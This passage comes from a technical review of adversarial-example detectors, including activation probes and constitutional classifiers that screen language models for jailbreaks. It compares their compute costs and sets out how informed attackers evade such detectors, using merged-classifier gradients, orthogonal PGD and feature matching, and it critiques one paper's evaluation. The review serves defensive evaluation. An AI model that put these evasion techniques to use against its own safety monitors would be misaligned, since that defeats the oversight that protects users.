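| With self-attention probe | 40.3 | 7.0 |
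| With ToxicChat-T5 (0.78 billion parameters) | 88.3 | 8.0 |
| With WildGuard (7 billion) | 100.3 | 21.1 |
| With Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | 123.2 | 22.8 |

The most accurate probe, which uses self-attention, added 52% to the time, so reading existing activations can add substantial time. All three probes were still much faster than the separate guards.

The test conditions favoured the probes, however. The language model generated only one token per prompt, so any fixed delay looked large compared with the time it took to answer. The guards also had to finish before the language model started, although an operator could run both at once. ToxicChat-T5 has about a quarter as many parameters as Llama-3.2-3B but added more than twice Llama's own time, so the results must depend on more than model size. The memory savings are more certain, because a separate guard has to be loaded however the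 operator schedules it.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first classifiers increased computation by 23.7%, while the 2026 system would add about 1% if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues measured the 2026 system's fortyfold cost reduction against a different baseline, an intermediate design in which a single classifier reads each answer together with its prompt. That design was more robust than the previous system but cost 50% more. If the previous system's cost is 100, the single classifier cost 150, a pair of separate classifiers cost 27.8, and the final system with a probe cost 3.5. The final system is therefore about 43 times cheaper than the single classifier and 29 times cheaper than the previous system.

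Much of this reduction came from changes other than the probe. A newer classifier model and more efficient software cut compute to about a third. Using a lighter classifier to screen traffic for a heavier one brought the total reduction to a factor of 5.4. Replacing the lighter classifier with a probe then cut compute by a further factor of about eight.

A rough calculation shows where the factor of eight comes from. The cheap classifier cost a third as much to run as the expensive one, read everything, and passed on about 10% of traffic. The probe costs almost nothing and passes on about 5.5%. With the cost of the expensive classifier set at 1, the ratio is

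$$\frac{\tfrac13 + 0.10}{0 + 0.055} \approx 7.9 .$$

The probe uses so little compute that counting it as zero is reasonable. For a 46-layer model with 4,096 activations per layer, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate model with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion. Nearly all of the remaining 1% overhead therefore comes from the separate classifier.

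The system that uses less compute may inconvenience users slightly more than the pair of separate classifiers. It refused 0.050% of production traffic, compared with 0.036% for the pair and 0.073% for the previous system.

### How large a classifier a probe can replace

In 2025 tests, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a linear probe performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the main model. A retrained copy of the main model's last layer performed slightly better than a classifier about 25% the size of the main model.

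A probe that replaces a classifier adding about 2% to the main model's computation saves at most that 2%. The retrained layer saves far more, because it adds perhaps 4% and replaces a classifier that adds about 25%. The 4% figure is only illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the details of its models confidential. The researchers also note that small separate classifiers could become more competitive with longer training or distillation from a larger model.

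A built-in detector can be slower for the user than a separate classifier. The retrained layer needs the main model to read a question added to the end of the prompt, which can delay the answer, while a small separate classifier can read the prompt in parallel without delaying it. Built-in detectors are faster at checking the answer as the model writes it, because their scores can be ready with each new token, while a separate classifier is at least one pass behind.

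### Separate detectors that leave the model alone

Some separate detectors are slow to run but need no changes to the protected model. *ViTGuard* (Sun, Nwodo and colleagues, 2024) hides a random half of an image's patches and uses a separate autoencoder to reconstruct them from the rest. The protected vision transformer then processes both the original and the reconstructed image. If the attention patterns or CLS states differ too much between the two, the system flags the original as adversarial.

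The autoencoder takes 2.4 ms per image and the classifier takes 0.2 ms. The classifier runs twice, so the total is about 2.8 ms, 14 times as long as classification alone. For attacks confined to a few patches, the autoencoder also runs twice to reconstruct the whole image, which brings the total to about 5.2 ms. Sun and colleagues consider the delay acceptable for the protection it gives, and suggest a smaller autoencoder for simpler images.

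*RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for text, using a published model that has already learned to recognise replaced words. The method uses this model to find the five most suspicious words in a text, hides them, and measures how much the protected classifier's confidence changes. On 2,444 news texts, this took 35.3 seconds, about four times the 8.9 seconds for the classifier alone, although the paper describes it as "only marginally above" the classifier's own time. Running the classifier twice takes about half of the total, which limits how much time a smaller detector can save. Reducing the detector from 335 million to 14 million parameters brought the total down to 28.8 seconds, with some loss of accuracy.

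In the same tests, MLE and RDE, two methods that use the protected model's own features, took 40.6 and 63.9 seconds. Both were slower than RTD-Guard, which uses a separate network. As with neural rejection, reusing a model's features saves little time if the calculation that follows is slow.

### What training and maintenance add

These running times don't include training. In ordinary training, the network makes one pass over each example per round, running forwards to get an answer and backwards to get a gradient. Creating an attack with $k$ steps of PGD takes $k$ more passes, and training on the attacked copy takes another, for a total of $k+2$. Training would therefore take about five times as much computation with three steps, and about twelve times as much with ten. AiTViT's training time is unpublished.

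Most of the extra training compute goes to adversarial training, so a defender who already plans to train that way can add a detection token with little additional compute. For anyone else, the detector could increase training compute several times over.

ADFAR's training set is four times the size of the original because it contains the original sentences, an attacked copy of each, and reworded versions of both. TextFooler has to search for each attack word by word, repeatedly querying the model. The developers run this search only once, before training, but one of their datasets has 433,000 examples.

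Probes take much less compute to train because the main model doesn't change. Meyoyan and Del Corro could save its activations once and reuse them, and they tried about 100 configurations per dataset. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that their probe needed only about a quarter of the available training data.

ViTGuard's autoencoder trains for 250 to 500 rounds on clean images only, though its developers used one simple attack to choose which layer of the classifier to read. RTD-Guard needs no training, only a detection threshold.

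Over time, maintenance may matter more than the first training run. If a new attack gets past AiTViT, the defender has to retrain the shared network and check that it still classifies modulations correctly. With a probe or a separate detector, the defender can leave the classifier unchanged.

Each new main model needs a new probe, whereas a separate classifier that reads only text can keep working across model updates. Anthropic's researchers, for example, used one probe on Claude Sonnet 4 in their experiments and needed another for Sonnet 4.5 in the production trial. Zhang and colleagues argue that maintaining two kinds of model is a burden. This is true of neural rejection, but combining the models also makes each part harder to replace.

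### The price of a second opinion

Sharing a network also means giving up a second, more independent judgement, since one distortion could mislead both the classifier and the detector.

In tests on previously collected jailbreaks, Anthropic's combination of a probe and a separate classifier could outperform the classifier alone with about a hundredth of the computation. Meyoyan and Del Corro accept that a dedicated guard model may still be necessary where threats change quickly.

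Whether the second opinion is worth paying for depends on how much harm a missed attack causes. Suppose a separate detector costs $c$ per input and catches an extra share $m$ of attacks, attacks make up a share $a$ of inputs, and each missed attack causes damage $D$. Running the detector on every input is worthwhile if

$$a\,m\,D > c .$$

If one input in 10,000 is an attack and the detector catches an extra 5% of attacks, running it on every input is worthwhile only if the harm from a missed attack, $D$, is more than 200,000 times the cost of running the detector on one input, $c$. If a probe selects 5.5% of inputs for the detector, and those include the extra attacks it catches, the threshold falls to 11,000 times $c$. The detector could easily be worth that cost in a service trying to prevent help with biological weapons, but it might not be in a battery-powered radio receiver.

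## How earlier built-in detectors fared against informed attackers

A detector that needs little compute is still of little use if it stops working once attackers know about it. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, almost all of them convolutional networks rather than transformers. The attacks that researchers developed between 2017 and 2021 are still the standard test for new detectors.

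### A detector branch on a frozen network

In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) built an early detector similar to today's probes. They attached a small convolutional network to an inner layer of a 32-layer ResNet, a type of convolutional network, that classified 91.3% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The detector outputs the probability that an input has been attacked. To train it, they made an attacked copy of every training image, froze the classifier's weights, and taught the detector to tell the originals from the copies.

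The branch usually worked best at a middle layer, where the features are already fairly abstract but the image still has its full spatial resolution. A deeper layer worked better for DeepFool, an attack that steps towards the nearest boundary between classes.

Metzen and colleagues measured the detector's accuracy on equal numbers of original and attacked images, so guessing would score 50%. The detector scored above 80% for every attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and above 90% for every attack that pushed it below 10%. The L-infinity attacks were not easy to detect, because they changed each colour value by at most 1 to 4 steps out of 255, half the usual CIFAR-10 limit or less.

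When the experiment was repeated with VGG16, another convolutional network, on ten classes of ImageNet photographs, the detector was at least 85% accurate on every attack except a weak L2 attack, where it did no better than guessing. A detector trained on a stronger version of the same attack recognised the weak version with 78% accuracy. The weak attack therefore did leave detectable traces, but the detector trained on it had not learned to find them.

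Detectors trained on small perturbations also worked on larger ones, but those trained on large perturbations worked much less well on smaller ones. Detectors also generalised unevenly across attacks. On the ImageNet photographs, a detector trained on the one-step attack scored 89% against that attack but only 61% against the L2 version of DeepFool, while a detector trained on the L-infinity version of DeepFool scored at least 81% against all five attacks. On CIFAR-10, however, detectors trained on DeepFool generalised poorly and training on an iterative attack (PGD without a random start) worked better, so a defender could not have known in advance which attack to train on.

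### The dynamic adversary

All those attacks ignored the detector. Metzen and colleagues then designed what they called a dynamic adversary, an attacker who has the gradients of both networks. At each step, it changes the image by

$$\alpha\Big[(1-\sigma)\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J_{\text{cls}}\big)+\sigma\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J_{\text{det}}\big)\Big].$$

Here $J_{\text{cls}}$ is the classifier's loss for the correct label, $J_{\text{det}}$ is the detector's loss for the output "attack", and $\alpha$ is the step size. The factor $\sigma$ shifts the attack's focus from the classifier at $\sigma=0$ to the detector at $\sigma=1$.

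The original detector failed against this attack. With $\sigma$ at 0.3 or 0.4, its accuracy fell almost to 50%, and the classifier labelled fewer than 30% of the attacked images correctly. The perturbation was only $1/255$, an eighth of the usual limit.

To harden the detector, they generated new attacks for every training batch instead of preparing them once. The attacker modified each image with probability one half and drew a random $\sigma$ between 0 and 1, so the detector trained against attackers with many different priorities. Training was stable, although the detector and attacker could have kept adapting to each other indefinitely. The hardened detector stayed above 70% accuracy for every $\sigma$ they tried.

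That was a real improvement, but 70% is still modest. If original and attacked images counted equally, a detector could score 70% by flagging 45% of attacks with a 5% false alarm rate. The test also used the same kind of attack as the training, at a single, very small perturbation size.

Metzen and colleagues offered two explanations for the improvement. The hardened detector may leave fewer images that fool both networks, or the remaining ones may be scattered so irregularly that gradient methods have trouble finding them. The first would make the defence stronger, but if only the second is right, a better search would defeat it.

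They also pointed out that an operator can keep the detector's output private, so access to its gradient is a stronger assumption than access to the classifier's. Carlini and Wagner tested this argument later the same year.

### Ten detectors and three levels of knowledge

Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors from seven papers, against attackers with no, limited or full knowledge of the defence. Their attack looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label:

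$$\min_{x'}\; \|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\,\ell(x') .$$

The loss $\ell$ falls as the wrong label's score rises above the others, and a search finds a suitable value for the constant $c$. Almost any defence fails if the change is large enough, so the useful measure is how much a detector increases the average size of the change, called distortion.

Carlini and Wagner found Metzen's detector difficult to train. It caught 99% of attacks made by two simple methods. Against their own attack, which took no account of the detector, the best version they could train caught 81%, with a false alarm rate of 28%. Metzen's accuracy measure combines these two rates into a single figure, 76.5%, which obscures how often the detector flags harmless images.

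The detector failed completely against an informed attacker. The attack always found an image that the classifier mislabelled and the detector passed, and the mean distortion rose only from 0.169 to 0.227. The usual L-infinity limit on CIFAR-10 allows a distortion of about 1.7. However, Carlini and Wagner trained the detector branch on fixed attacks, so their result applies to the original detector and not the hardened one.

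The extra class of Grosse and colleagues also failed, although it had flagged 98.5% of attacks aimed at the unprotected network. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the protected network itself, they succeeded every time. These are the mean distortions for the informed attacks:

| Detector | Images | Without detector | With detector | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metzen's branch | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 | 34% |
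| Extra class (Grosse) | Digits | 2.05 | 2.26 | 10% |
| Separate classifier (Gong) | Digits | 2.05 | 2.31 | 13% |
| Randomised network (Feinman) | Digits | 2.05 | 3.68 | 80% |
| Density of last-layer features (Feinman) | Digits | 2.05 | 3.81 | 86% |

Keeping the parameters secret helped very little. To test the extra-class detector, Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half, trained a protected network on each half, and let the attacker see only one of them. Attacks built on the visible network fooled the hidden one 98% of the time, with a mean distortion of 5.3. The same experiment without a detector also gave 98%, with a distortion of 5.1. Attacks need more distortion to transfer to an unseen network, but the detector increased that distortion by only 4%.

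For Metzen's design, they assumed that the attacker had the classifier and a substitute for the detector. Attacks that fooled one detector fooled the other 84% of the time, or 98% if the attacker accepted 28% more distortion. (These two figures are for digits, although Metzen's detector was meant for CIFAR-10.)

Detectors that used a second neural network, or extra layers on the first, were the least effective group. The most resistant defence on CIFAR-10 was the randomised network, which switches off random units and flags an image if the predictions vary too much. It raised the distortion attackers needed about fivefold, to 1.1, but a person still could not see the change.

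A real statistical difference can also mislead. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that attacked digits differ from clean ones in their last principal components, the directions in which clean images vary least. Carlini and Wagner confirmed the difference and traced it to the border of the image, where clean digits are almost always pure black and attacks leave faint marks. An attacker can avoid detection by leaving the border unchanged. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no such border.

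### Classifier and detector as one larger classifier

These attacks work because a neural detector is differentiable, the same property that allows it to be trained with gradients. An attacker can compute how the detector's output responds to a small change in any part of the input, then use that gradient to find changes that avoid detection.

Carlini and Wagner made this concrete by merging the two networks. Let $Z_F(x)_i$ be the classifier's score for class $i$, and $Z_D(x)$ the detector's score, which is positive when it flags the input. They defined a combined classifier with one additional class:

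$$G(x)_i=\begin{cases} Z_F(x)_i & \text{for } i\le N,\\[2pt] \big(Z_D(x)+1\big)\,\max_j Z_F(x)_j & \text{for } i=N+1 .\end{cases}$$

Suppose the highest ordinary score is 8. If the detector's score is 0.5, the additional class has the highest score, 12, so the input counts as an attack. If the detector's score is −0.5, the additional class scores only 4, so the input is assigned to the ordinary class that scored 8. Whenever the highest ordinary score is positive, $G$ therefore produces the same result as the two networks together.

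An image that $G$ puts in the wrong ordinary class has fooled both networks. Because $G$ is itself a classifier, a standard attack can find such an image. The detector therefore helps only as far as $G$ is harder to fool than the original classifier, and adding an output does not by itself make a network harder to fool.

The same reasoning applies to several detectors at once, since the combined classifier can use the highest score among them. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) combined Metzen's branch with Gong's separate classifier and Feinman's density estimate, and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. The average distortion needed for a successful attack on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.11 to 0.18, which was still too small to see.

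They also tested how often an attack built to evade one detector evaded the others. Attacks built against Metzen's branch got past Gong's classifier 51% of the time and past the density estimate 92% of the time. Attacks built against the density estimate got past the other two only about 20% of the time. The detectors' errors were thus partly independent, but an attacker who took all three into account still evaded the combination. A probe combined with a separate classifier may have the same weakness.

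### Why adding two gradients can make a detector look strong

Developers who want to test a detector fairly often add the two objectives, fooling the classifier and evading the detector, with a weight $\lambda$, and follow the gradient of the sum. This often produces a weak attack. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, describe the main fault as perturbation waste, in which the attack uses the permitted change on a goal it has already reached.

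Suppose an attack minimises $f+g$, where $f$ is the classifier's margin for the correct label and $g$ is the detector's score. The attack succeeds only if both are negative. One candidate image has $f=1$ and $g=-4$, and another has $f=-0.5$ and $g=-0.5$. The sums are −3 and −1, so minimising the sum selects the first image, which fails because the classifier still labels it correctly. The second image would have succeeded. Even a perfect optimiser would make this choice, and the developer would record a success for the defence.

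A different $\lambda$ might fix this case, but nobody knows the right value in advance, and it can change during a search. The two gradients may also differ so much in size that the smaller one has little effect, or point in nearly opposite directions, so that each step towards one goal undoes progress towards the other.

Metzen's dynamic adversary avoids the difference in size by using only the signs of the two gradients. Where the signs agree, a colour value moves by the full step. Where they disagree, it moves by $1-2\sigma$ of a step in the classifier's direction. If $\sigma$ is below one half, the detector's gradient can shrink a move but never reverse it, and if $\sigma$ is above one half, the same is true of the classifier's gradient. A fixed $\sigma$ therefore favours the same goal at every pixel where the signs disagree. This restricted attack was enough to break the original detector,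 but it is much weaker evidence that the hardened detector was robust, because a more flexible attack might have lowered the 70%.

Carlini and Wagner's first attack on the randomised network made its detector seem fairly robust. They merged the network's uncertainty score into their combined classifier, and the defence still caught 60% of the attacks. They then found that the score changed on a scale poorly suited to gradient descent, replaced the loss with a better one, and fooled the defence 98% of the time.

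### Later re-evaluations

By 2020 most developers had accepted that they should attack their own defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) says an adaptive attack must come after the defence is complete, so any later change to the defence requires an attack designed for the new version. The paper also recommends running several attacks and counting the most successful one for each image, because averaging over attacks hides the defence's weakest point.

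In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences, nearly all of which their developers had tested with adaptive attacks. The team circumvented all thirteen, mostly with simpler attacks that had better-chosen objectives. One detector compared the classifier's scores before and after adding random noise, and its developers had reported a detection rate of 71.4% on CIFAR-10. The new attack fooled the classifier every time and was never detected. Another detector's developers had tested it with an attack that combined four loss terms. A simpler attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero, also without being detected.

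Bryniarski and colleagues then attacked four more detectors that nobody had yet broken. Their attack has to produce the intended wrong label and escape detection. It works on whichever goal it has not yet reached and avoids undoing the other. The table gives the share of attacks that achieved both at a false alarm rate of 5%. The original figures come from the detectors' developers, and the limits on the size of the image changes are for pixel values from 0 to 1.

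| Detector | Original figure | New attack, limit 0.01 | New attack, limit 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot (planted weaknesses that attract attacks) | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Dense Layer Analysis (hidden activations) | at most 13% | 83% | 100% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency (two related classifiers) | at most 9% | 93% | 100% |
| Steganalysis (statistics of neighbouring pixels) | 3% | 99% | 100% |

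Dense Layer Analysis is the most relevant to probes, because it trains a second classifier on the activations of an unchanged network. It resisted small perturbations better than the other three. At the larger limit, 86.5% of attacks still succeeded, even with the detector set to flag half of all benign images. The steganalysis result is slightly less direct evidence, because Bryniarski and colleagues replaced the original final classifier, which was not differentiable, with a small neural network. The pixel statistics were not differentiable either, but this did not protect the detector, because a smooth approximation was enough to guide the attack.

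### Detectors trained on attacks that try to evade them

One of the thirteen defences kept part of its robustness. It used a separate detector for each class and trained them on worst-case perturbations, much as Metzen and colleagues had done with their hardened branch. Tramèr and colleagues had expected it to hold because its developers seemed to have done everything right. But the test objective was flawed because it rewarded raising the score of any wrong class's detector, although only the predicted class's detector mattered.

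With a corrected attack objective and a 5% false alarm rate, accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11% for one version and from 55% to 37% for the other. More attack steps and restarts lowered these figures by only about one more point, so they are probably close to the true values. Even the better version did worse than ordinary adversarial training, which has no detector.

Researchers have continued to train detectors against their own attackers. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) treats this as a contest in which the attacker adjusts the image and the defender adjusts only the detector's weights. In the most informative recent test, *Learning to Verify* (2026), Vashagh and Razavi-Far left a ResNet-18 classifier unchanged and trained a copy of it as a verifier. During training, attacks targeted both networks while the verifier learned to give the correct label. In use, the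 system rejects an image if the verifier assigns too little probability to the classifier's label.

They compared this with simpler detectors, including a logistic classifier on the network's activations, and aimed the attacks at each detector in turn. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks that each detector caught at a false alarm rate of 5%. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and STL-10 contains larger photographs of animals and vehicles.

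| Dataset | Activation detector, L-infinity | Verifier, L-infinity | Verifier, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 38.8 | 2.7 |
| SVHN | 0 | 41.7 | 2.4 |
| STL-10 | 0 | 46.9 | 62.0 |

On CIFAR-10, the activation detector had an AUC of 0.03, so it nearly always scored attacked images as less suspicious than clean ones. The verifier did much better, almost entirely because it was trained on evasive attacks. Removing that training raised the share of CIFAR-10 attacks that got through from 53.8% to 99.8%.

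The collapse under L2 attacks is partly due to the size of the changes allowed. The L2 attack could change an image by an L2 distance of 3.0, while the L-infinity limit allows only about 1.7 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN images. STL-10 images have nine times as many pixels, so at full resolution the L-infinity limit allows about 5.2, and the verifier did better against the L2 attack there. This difference in size weakens the result as evidence about the choice of norm, but the result still shows that the protection can nearly vanish outside the training conditions.

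The verifier has kept some robustness against informed attackers, but it is a complete second network, and built-in detectors are attractive because they don't need one.

### What carries over to transformers

The argument from gradients applies to transformers as well as convolutional networks. A vision transformer's patch projection, attention and output layers are all differentiable, so an attacker with the weights can compute a gradient for a detection token or a probe as easily as for a convolutional branch. This takes slightly less compute when the detector and classifier share a forward pass. If the transformer detects attacks through an extra class, the attacker doesn't need to merge the classifier and detector, because they are already a single classifier.

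Tramèr and colleagues broke some detectors by making an attacked image's internal features match those of a clean image from another class, a method especially relevant to probes. If the match is close enough, a head that reads those features cannot flag the attack without also flagging the clean image. Training the head better would not help, because the features no longer contain the information it needs. Reading several layers should make matching harder, and earlier work suggests that the features of adversarially trained networks are hard to match. It is not yet known how much either would protect a transformer.

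The numbers are less likely to carry over to transformers. The 34% increase in distortion was measured for one branch on one ResNet, and attention might spread the traces of an attack in ways that make them harder or easier to hide. The earlier work also has no close counterpart to AiTViT's joint training on fresh attacks. Such training could make the shared features harder to manipulate, or it could let the attacker manipulate a single set of features to fool both the classifier and the detector.

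Wu and colleagues' published scores for their vision transformer probe include Carlini and Wagner's attack, a stronger test than many early detectors had faced, but no attack designed to evade the probe. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) includes informed attacks on a different kind of detector, which uses fixed image-and-text models, some of them containing vision transformers. That detector examines how strongly an image matches many text descriptions, so its results cannot establish how a detection token or an activation probe would fare.

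Adaptive tests of language-model safeguards in 2025 and 2026 have been similarly discouraging. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) states that finding a defence that withstands a strong informed attacker is an open problem.

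## How the detection token was tested, and how far the tests reach

Zhang and colleagues tested AiTViT against attackers who know about the detection token and can read all the network's weights. The token flagged most of these attacks, and under strong perturbations AiTViT missed far fewer than the defences it was compared with. However, Zhang and colleagues published no separate false alarm rate, and their attack is weaker in several ways than one an informed attacker could build.

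### The signals and the size of the perturbations

The main test used 1,000 recordings from RML2016.10a at an SNR of 10 dB, plus an attacked copy of each. The four baselines were ATARD, neural rejection, and two vision transformers, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. Of these, only neural rejection can flag a signal, so for the other three, every wrong label on an attacked signal counts as a miss.

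A second dataset, RDL2021.12, is closer to real radio conditions. Its 110,000 recordings, all at 10 dB, include noise with sudden strong bursts, as well as fading, which occurs when copies of a signal arrive by several paths and interfere. Zhang and colleagues cleaned these recordings with a median filter and discarded values more than one standard deviation from zero. They do not state whether they added the perturbation before or after this cleaning. If they added it before, the cleaning may have removed part of the attack.

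Their formula for the size of a perturbation also gives its size relative to the recording:

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\|x\|_2} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{PNR}}{\mathrm{SNR}+1}} .$$

An SNR of 10 dB is a ratio of 10, and a PNR of 0 dB is a ratio of 1, so the perturbation's norm is $\sqrt{1/11}$, or about 30%, of the recording's. At a PNR of −10 dB it is about 9.5%, and at −15 dB about 5.4%.

These changes are fairly large by the standards of image research. For a uniformly mid-grey image, the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 allows a change of about 6% of the image's norm. A PNR of 0 dB still counts as imperceptible in radio, but it gives the detector a large change to detect.

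### What the tests found

The table shows the results on RML2016.10a for PGD and the one-step fast gradient method. The last column gives AiTViT's approximate lead in overall accuracy over the adversarially trained transformer, in percentage points.

| Attack | PNR | Flagged by AiTViT | Missed by AiTViT | Missed by the baselines | Lead in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | −10 dB | 80% | at most 20% | not stated | 10 |
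| PGD | 0 dB | 68% | 32% | almost 100% | not stated |
| One-step | −10 dB | 85% | at most 15% | not stated | 13 |
| One-step | 0 dB | 89% | almost 0% | 58% to 73% | not stated |

Under PGD at 0 dB, the classifier mislabelled almost all the attacked signals that the token did not flag, so nearly all the protection came from the token. Under the one-step attack at the same size, the token did not flag 11% of the signals, and the classifier labelled nearly all of those correctly. AiTViT had no clear advantage at PNRs below about −15 dB.

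Zhang and colleagues also used BIM, with an L-infinity limit $\tau$ on the change to each value. AiTViT missed 10% to 20% of these attacks, while the baselines' miss rates rose above 90%. At $\tau = 0.0012$, AiTViT was about 23 points more accurate than ATARD and the adversarially trained transformer, and 35 points more accurate than neural rejection.

On the fading recordings, AiTViT's miss rate under PGD was as low as 13%, compared with almost 100% for the baselines. For this dataset, the researchers measured the perturbation's power relative to the bursty noise alone, which makes up half of the total noise power. At a ratio of −10 dB, where the perturbation has a twentieth of the total noise power, AiTViT was about 25 percentage points more accurate than the adversarially trained transformer.

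The test gave the attacker an advantage that a sender in the military scenario would not have. The algorithm computes each perturbation from the finished recording, including the noise. A real sender would have to choose the perturbation before transmission, without knowing what noise the eavesdropper's receiver would pick up. Some of the attacks that succeeded in the test might therefore fail over the air.

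### What the accuracy figure hides

Zhang and colleagues define accuracy over all 2,000 signals, half benign and half attacked. If $b$ is the share of benign signals that count as correct and $m$ is the miss rate, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{b + (1-m)}{2} .$$

A network could gain ten points of accuracy by catching 20% more attacks, or lose ten by mishandling 20% more benign signals. It is also unclear when a benign signal counts as correctly handled. The researchers describe accuracy as the share of signals that the system correctly classifies or recognises as anomalous. Read literally, this would count a benign signal with the right modulation label as a success even if the token had flagged it, so false alarms would barely affect the figure.

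The published numbers give a hint that benign signals may have suffered. The formula implies that

$$\Delta b = 2\,\Delta\text{accuracy} + \Delta m ,$$

where each $\Delta$ is AiTViT's value minus the baseline's. Take the BIM results and suppose that the published miss rates applied at $\tau = 0.0012$. AiTViT's miss rate would then be at least 70 points lower than the adversarially trained transformer's, which by itself should raise accuracy by at least 35 points. The actual lead was 23 points, so AiTViT would have handled at least 24 points fewer benign signals correctly. The same calculation for the fading recordings gives a loss of about 37 points.

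Those losses may not be real, because the published miss rates lack a perturbation size and the baselines may have passed 90% only under stronger attacks. But a loss of that size would completely change the assessment of AiTViT, and a published false alarm rate would have confirmed it or ruled it out.

The comparison with neural rejection has a related problem, because neural rejection's miss rate depends on how strict its rejection threshold is. Without both systems' false alarm rates, readers can't tell how much of AiTViT's lead comes from better detection and how much from a stricter threshold. The paper also gives attack algorithms only for AiTViT, so it is unclear whether the attacks on neural rejection were also designed to avoid rejection.

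### Why a small false alarm rate matters

Suppose one signal in 1,000 is an attack, and the detector catches 80% of attacks, as AiTViT did under PGD at −10 dB. Assume, for illustration, that it also flags 5% of benign signals. Then 100,000 signals would include 100 attacks and 99,900 benign signals. The detector would raise 80 true alarms and 4,995 false ones, so about 1.6% of its alarms would be real.

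For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.08%. A test with 1,000 benign signals is too small to measure such a rate, because even if the detector flagged none of them, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3% at 95% confidence. RML2016.10a has about 5,500 test recordings at 10 dB and another 104,500 at other noise levels, and running them through the detector requires no attacks.

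The acceptable false-alarm rate depends on where the detector operates. An enemy who wants to hide a modulation might perturb every transmission. If half of the signals were attacks, 94% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. In civilian spectrum monitoring, where attacks are probably rare, false alarms would far outnumber real ones.

The token might also behave differently at other noise levels. The network was trained on signals from −20 to 18 dB, but the robustness tests used only 10 dB. In very noisy recordings, the token could plausibly flag ordinary noise as a perturbation or miss a perturbation hidden by the noise.

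### How the attack works, and where it falls short

The PGD attack on AiTViT adds two gradients, one for each output:

$$g = \nabla_x L\big(f^1(x), y\big) + \nabla_x L\big(f^2(x), \text{adversarial}\big) .$$

Moving along $g$ raises both losses, so the network becomes less likely to choose the correct modulation and less likely to flag the signal. The attack stops once the network misclassifies the signal and fails to flag it. Zhang and colleagues deserve credit for testing this attack, because attacking the classifier alone would have provided little evidence of how the defense performs against an informed attacker.

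The two gradients have equal weight on paper, but not in practice. Let $p$ be the probability that the network gives to "adversarial", and let $s$ be its "adversarial" score minus its "benign" score. The second gradient is then

$$\nabla_x(-\log p) = -(1-p)\,\nabla_x s .$$

When the detector is 99% sure of an attack, the factor $1-p$ is 0.01, so the attack puts almost no weight on evading detection when evasion matters most. The classifier's gradient has a similar factor, which grows as the probability of the correct modulation falls. When that probability is 1% and one wrong modulation has most of the rest, the factor is 0.99. If the two outputs are otherwise equally sensitive, the attack then puts about 99 times as much weight on fooling a classifier it has already fooled as on evading the detector. This is a severe case of the perturbation waste that Bryniarski and colleagues described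 in 2021.

The attack on AiTViT also uses a fixed step size of 0.001 and the cross-entropy loss. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) identifies fixed steps and this loss as two reasons why PGD can make a network look more robust than it is. The attack also multiplies the step size by the gradient without first dividing the gradient by its length. It therefore barely changes the input where the losses are flat, and its failure can be mistaken for robustness.

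### Every perturbation has the full size

An ordinary projection shortens a perturbation only when it exceeds the limit. Zhang and colleagues give the formula for this, but use another one that rescales the perturbation to exactly the permitted size after every step:

$$x' = x_0 + \varepsilon\,\frac{x^*-x_0}{\|x^*-x_0\|_2} .$$

Here $x_0$ is the original signal and $x^*$ is the result of the latest step. They chose this version to report results for a particular PNR, which is reasonable when the only goal is to change a label. With a detector, however, a stronger perturbation may also be easier to notice. An attacker with a limit of 0 dB could use a perturbation of −6 dB if that one changes the label and avoids the flag, but the test doesn't include this option.

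The one-step attack results show the effect, with the token flagging 85% of attacks at −10 dB and 89% at 0 dB. A larger limit should never make an attacker easier to catch. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a widely used guide to testing defences, treats falling attack success under a larger limit as a sign of a flawed attack. For PGD, detection fell from 80% to 68%, so full-size perturbations may suit that attack better on average. The best size could still vary from signal to signal, and an attacker can choose it separately for each one.

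### Gaps and contradictions in the algorithm

The published PGD loop has no limit on the number of steps. It ends only when the signal gets the wrong modulation label and the detection token doesn't flag it. As written, the loop could never return an attack that the token catches, so the miss rate would always be 100%. Since the token flagged 68% to 80% of the attacks, the program must have stopped unsuccessful runs after some number of steps. If that limit was ten, many of the caught attacks might have succeeded with more steps. A limit of 10,000 would make the results much more convincing.

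There is also a contradiction about the detector's part of the attack. The pseudocode raises the loss for the label "adversarial", as in the formula for $g$ above. In the explanation of PGD and BIM, however, Zhang and colleagues write that the attack uses the "true detection label" and give the symbol for "benign". Raising that loss would reverse the direction:

$$\nabla_x\big(-\log(1-p)\big) = +\,p\,\nabla_x s .$$

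The attack would then push signals towards detection. This mistake would be easy to make in code, because "benign" is the true label of the original signal. The results suggest that the program used the right label, since PGD evaded the token more often than the one-step attack, whose explanation and pseudocode agree. But this evidence is indirect, and the paper mentions no public code to check.

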